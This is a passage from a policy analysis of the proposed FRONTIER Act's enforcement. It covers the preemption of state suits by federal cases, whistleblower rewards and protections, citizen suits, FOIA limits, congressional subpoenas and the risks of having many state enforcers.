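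Suppose Ohio then finds that a developer knowingly made three false statements in a transparency report. Ohio must send its complaint to the U.S. Attorney General and the Under Secretary before it sues, or on the day it sues if earlier notice isn't feasible. The bill sets no waiting period, so Ohio could give notice on Monday and sue on Tuesday. The U.S. Attorney General may join the case, argue any point and appeal.

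### Could a weak federal case block a strong one?

If Ohio sues first and the U.S. Attorney General later sues over the same violations, the court must pause Ohio's case. If the federal government sues first, Ohio can't sue over those violations while the federal case is pending. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* described a similar power in the June discussion draft as letting the federal government "immediately freeze and override" a state lawsuit.

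Suppose Ohio seeks $300 million, and the Justice Department sues over the same three statements and settles for $1 million. Ohio's case can resume if the federal case ends "without a binding resolution on the merits". But if a judge enters the settlement as a final judgment, the developer will argue that the judgment has resolved the matter for good. The Justice Department could also let its case drag on for years, because the pause on Ohio's case has no time limit.

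The pause has some limits. If the federal case covers only one of the three statements, Ohio can go ahead with the other two. It could also sue under its general consumer protection law, which the bill leaves in place, as California has done in its case against OpenAI, but Ohio would have to prove a violation of that law instead.

Laidlaw, a waste company, once nearly arranged this kind of protection for itself. In 1992 Friends of the Earth gave notice that it would sue Laidlaw for polluting a river in South Carolina. Laidlaw persuaded the state to sue first, and Laidlaw's own lawyer wrote the state's complaint and paid the filing fee. The company and the state settled for $100,000 just before the notice period ended. But the Clean Water Act blocks a private suit only if the government is "diligently prosecuting" its own, and a judge found that the state hadn't been. The Friends of the Earth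 suit continued, and the court later imposed a penalty of $405,800.

The FRONTIER Act has no such condition. Congress could add one, but judges tend to presume that the government is diligent. It would help more to end the pause after a year unless a judge extends it, and to let the state object to a federal settlement before it becomes final.

### Whistleblowers

An employee may be the only person outside management who knows that a company's report is false. The FRONTIER Act would let members of the public report incidents confidentially, so an employee could use that channel. But the Under Secretary wouldn't have to read the employee's report, and the bill doesn't protect the employee from being fired.

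The sponsors dropped the June draft's whistleblower protections, which Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists among the draft's main requirements for frontier developers. Roll Call reported that a document Trahan's office released with the draft had described whistleblower standards as something the federal government could implement better than the states.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a separate bill that Sen. Chuck Grassley (R-Iowa) introduced in May 2025, would cover both employees and contractors. A worker who suffered retaliation could complain to the Labor Department, then go to federal court if the department didn't decide within 180 days. The worker could win reinstatement and double back pay. That would give workers a remedy that doesn't depend on the Commerce Department.

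California's SB 53 protects whistleblowers who work on the most serious risks. It also requires large developers to give these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel and to send anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation. These protections would probably survive the FRONTIER Act's preemption clause, which covers disclosures by developers, not by their employees. Utah State Rep. Doug Fiefia's bill would have given whistleblowers a right to sue, but it died after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast. He plans to reintroduce it next session.

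Protection from being fired may not be enough to persuade an employee with millions of dollars in company shares to report a violation. Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements threatened departing employees with the loss of vested equity if they criticized the company. The Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects when penalties exceed $1 million. If Congress copied this for AI, a 20% share of a $100 million penalty would be $20 million. But if the employee saw only a 10% chance that the government would sue and win, the reward would be worth $2 million on average, so rewards work worst when the government is reluctant to enforce.

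The False Claims Act partly avoids that problem by letting a whistleblower sue in the government's name and keep up to 30% of the money recovered, even if the Justice Department declines to take part. The department can still ask a judge to dismiss the case over the whistleblower's objection, and the Supreme Court said in 2023 that judges should rarely refuse.

### Citizen suits

The law behind the Toxics Release Inventory lets anyone sue a company that fails to file its report. The person must first give the company, the state and EPA 60 days' notice, and can't sue if EPA is already diligently pursuing the violation. People can also sue EPA for failing to carry out some of its own duties.

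The Supreme Court weakened citizen suits in *Steel Co. v. Citizens for a Better Environment* (1998). A Chicago company had filed no toxic-release reports since 1988. It filed all of them after an environmental group gave notice that it would sue, and the group sued anyway. The Court held that the group had no standing, because any penalty would go to the Treasury and wouldn't repair the harm from late reports. A company can therefore ignore the law for years and escape a citizen suit by filing within the notice period.

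A citizen suit under an AI law could still get a missing framework or transparency report published. It would be much less useful for enforcing a duty to file secret incident reports, because outsiders wouldn't know a report was missing and would have no right to read it. The FRONTIER Act doesn't allow citizen suits.

### What could journalists and Congress find out?

Under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), anyone can request federal records, and a judge can decide whether the government was right to withhold them. The FRONTIER Act's exemption for IVO assessment materials is partly justified, because the reports will describe weaknesses that an attacker could use. But the exemption also covers passages that a developer had no good reason to redact. If the Under Secretary accepted an excessive redaction, a journalist couldn't use FOIA to get a judge to review it. A narrower exemption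 would cover only the information that the bill allows developers to redact.

Congress can get more because its committees can subpoena a developer's unredacted records, and companies have few good legal grounds for refusing. The Democrats who take over in January 2027 have signaled that they will examine how AI companies disclose safety incidents, according to Lau and colleagues. Sen. Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, jokingly predicted a huge number of subpoenas. A new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in the House plans to quickly assess the causes of serious AI incidents, but it can't issue subpoenas because a caucus is an informal group.

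Federal officials are harder to compel. The House subpoenaed former White House counsel Don McGahn in April 2019, but he didn't testify until June 2021, after the administration he served in had left office. Congress can cut an agency's budget or embarrass its leaders, but it can't order the Justice Department to sue. Oversight also tends to weaken when the President's party controls Congress.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) could investigate why an agency isn't acting, but the bill asks it to study only the market for IVOs. Committee leaders could request a wider review. Congress should also require the Under Secretary's annual report to count late filings, suspected violations, referrals to the Justice Department and cases the department declined, as well as incidents.

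### The case for fewer enforcers

Keith reported that Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) pointed to online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal data they can use to do it. CCIA's economist estimates that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but according to Broadband Breakfast, that figure depends on the group's own assumptions. The estimate also concerns rules that differ from state to state, whereas under the FRONTIER Act many officials would enforce the same federal rules.

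Those officials could still make conflicting demands. One state's settlement might require a developer to keep all agent logs for five years, while another's might require it to delete customers' conversations after 30 days. States often avoid such conflicts by suing together. Gibson Dunn's *The Rise of the State Attorneys General* (2026) reports that about 86% of the 70 filings it counted were multistate.

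Political motives are a more serious worry. Voters elect the attorney general in 43 states, and suing an unpopular AI company is good publicity. In July 2025, Missouri's attorney general threatened four technology companies because their chatbots had supposedly ranked Trump poorly on antisemitism. But AI doesn't divide the states neatly by party. *2025's Most Notable State AG Activity By The Numbers* (Weaver, Cease and Kromm, 2026) found that attorneys general worked across party lines on AI that year, even as Democrats jointly challenged the administration on other issues.

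More recipients also mean more chances of a leak. If 30 state offices each had a 1% chance of a breach in a year, the chance of at least one breach would be about 26%. In 2022 California's Justice Department accidentally exposed personal information about roughly 192,000 applicants for concealed-carry gun permits. Letting state officials read the reports on a federal system, without downloading copies, would reduce the risk.

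A 60-day notice period, with an exception for urgent dangers, would give the Justice Department time to take over a case or warn a state about classified evidence. Joint guidance could settle routine questions, such as how long to keep logs. On bigger questions, such as what counts as "loss of control", Congress could let the Under Secretary write one definition that binds every enforcer. But an Under Secretary who opposed the law could define the term so narrowly that no state could enforce the law. The definition should therefore go through public comment, and states should have a clear right to challenge it in court.
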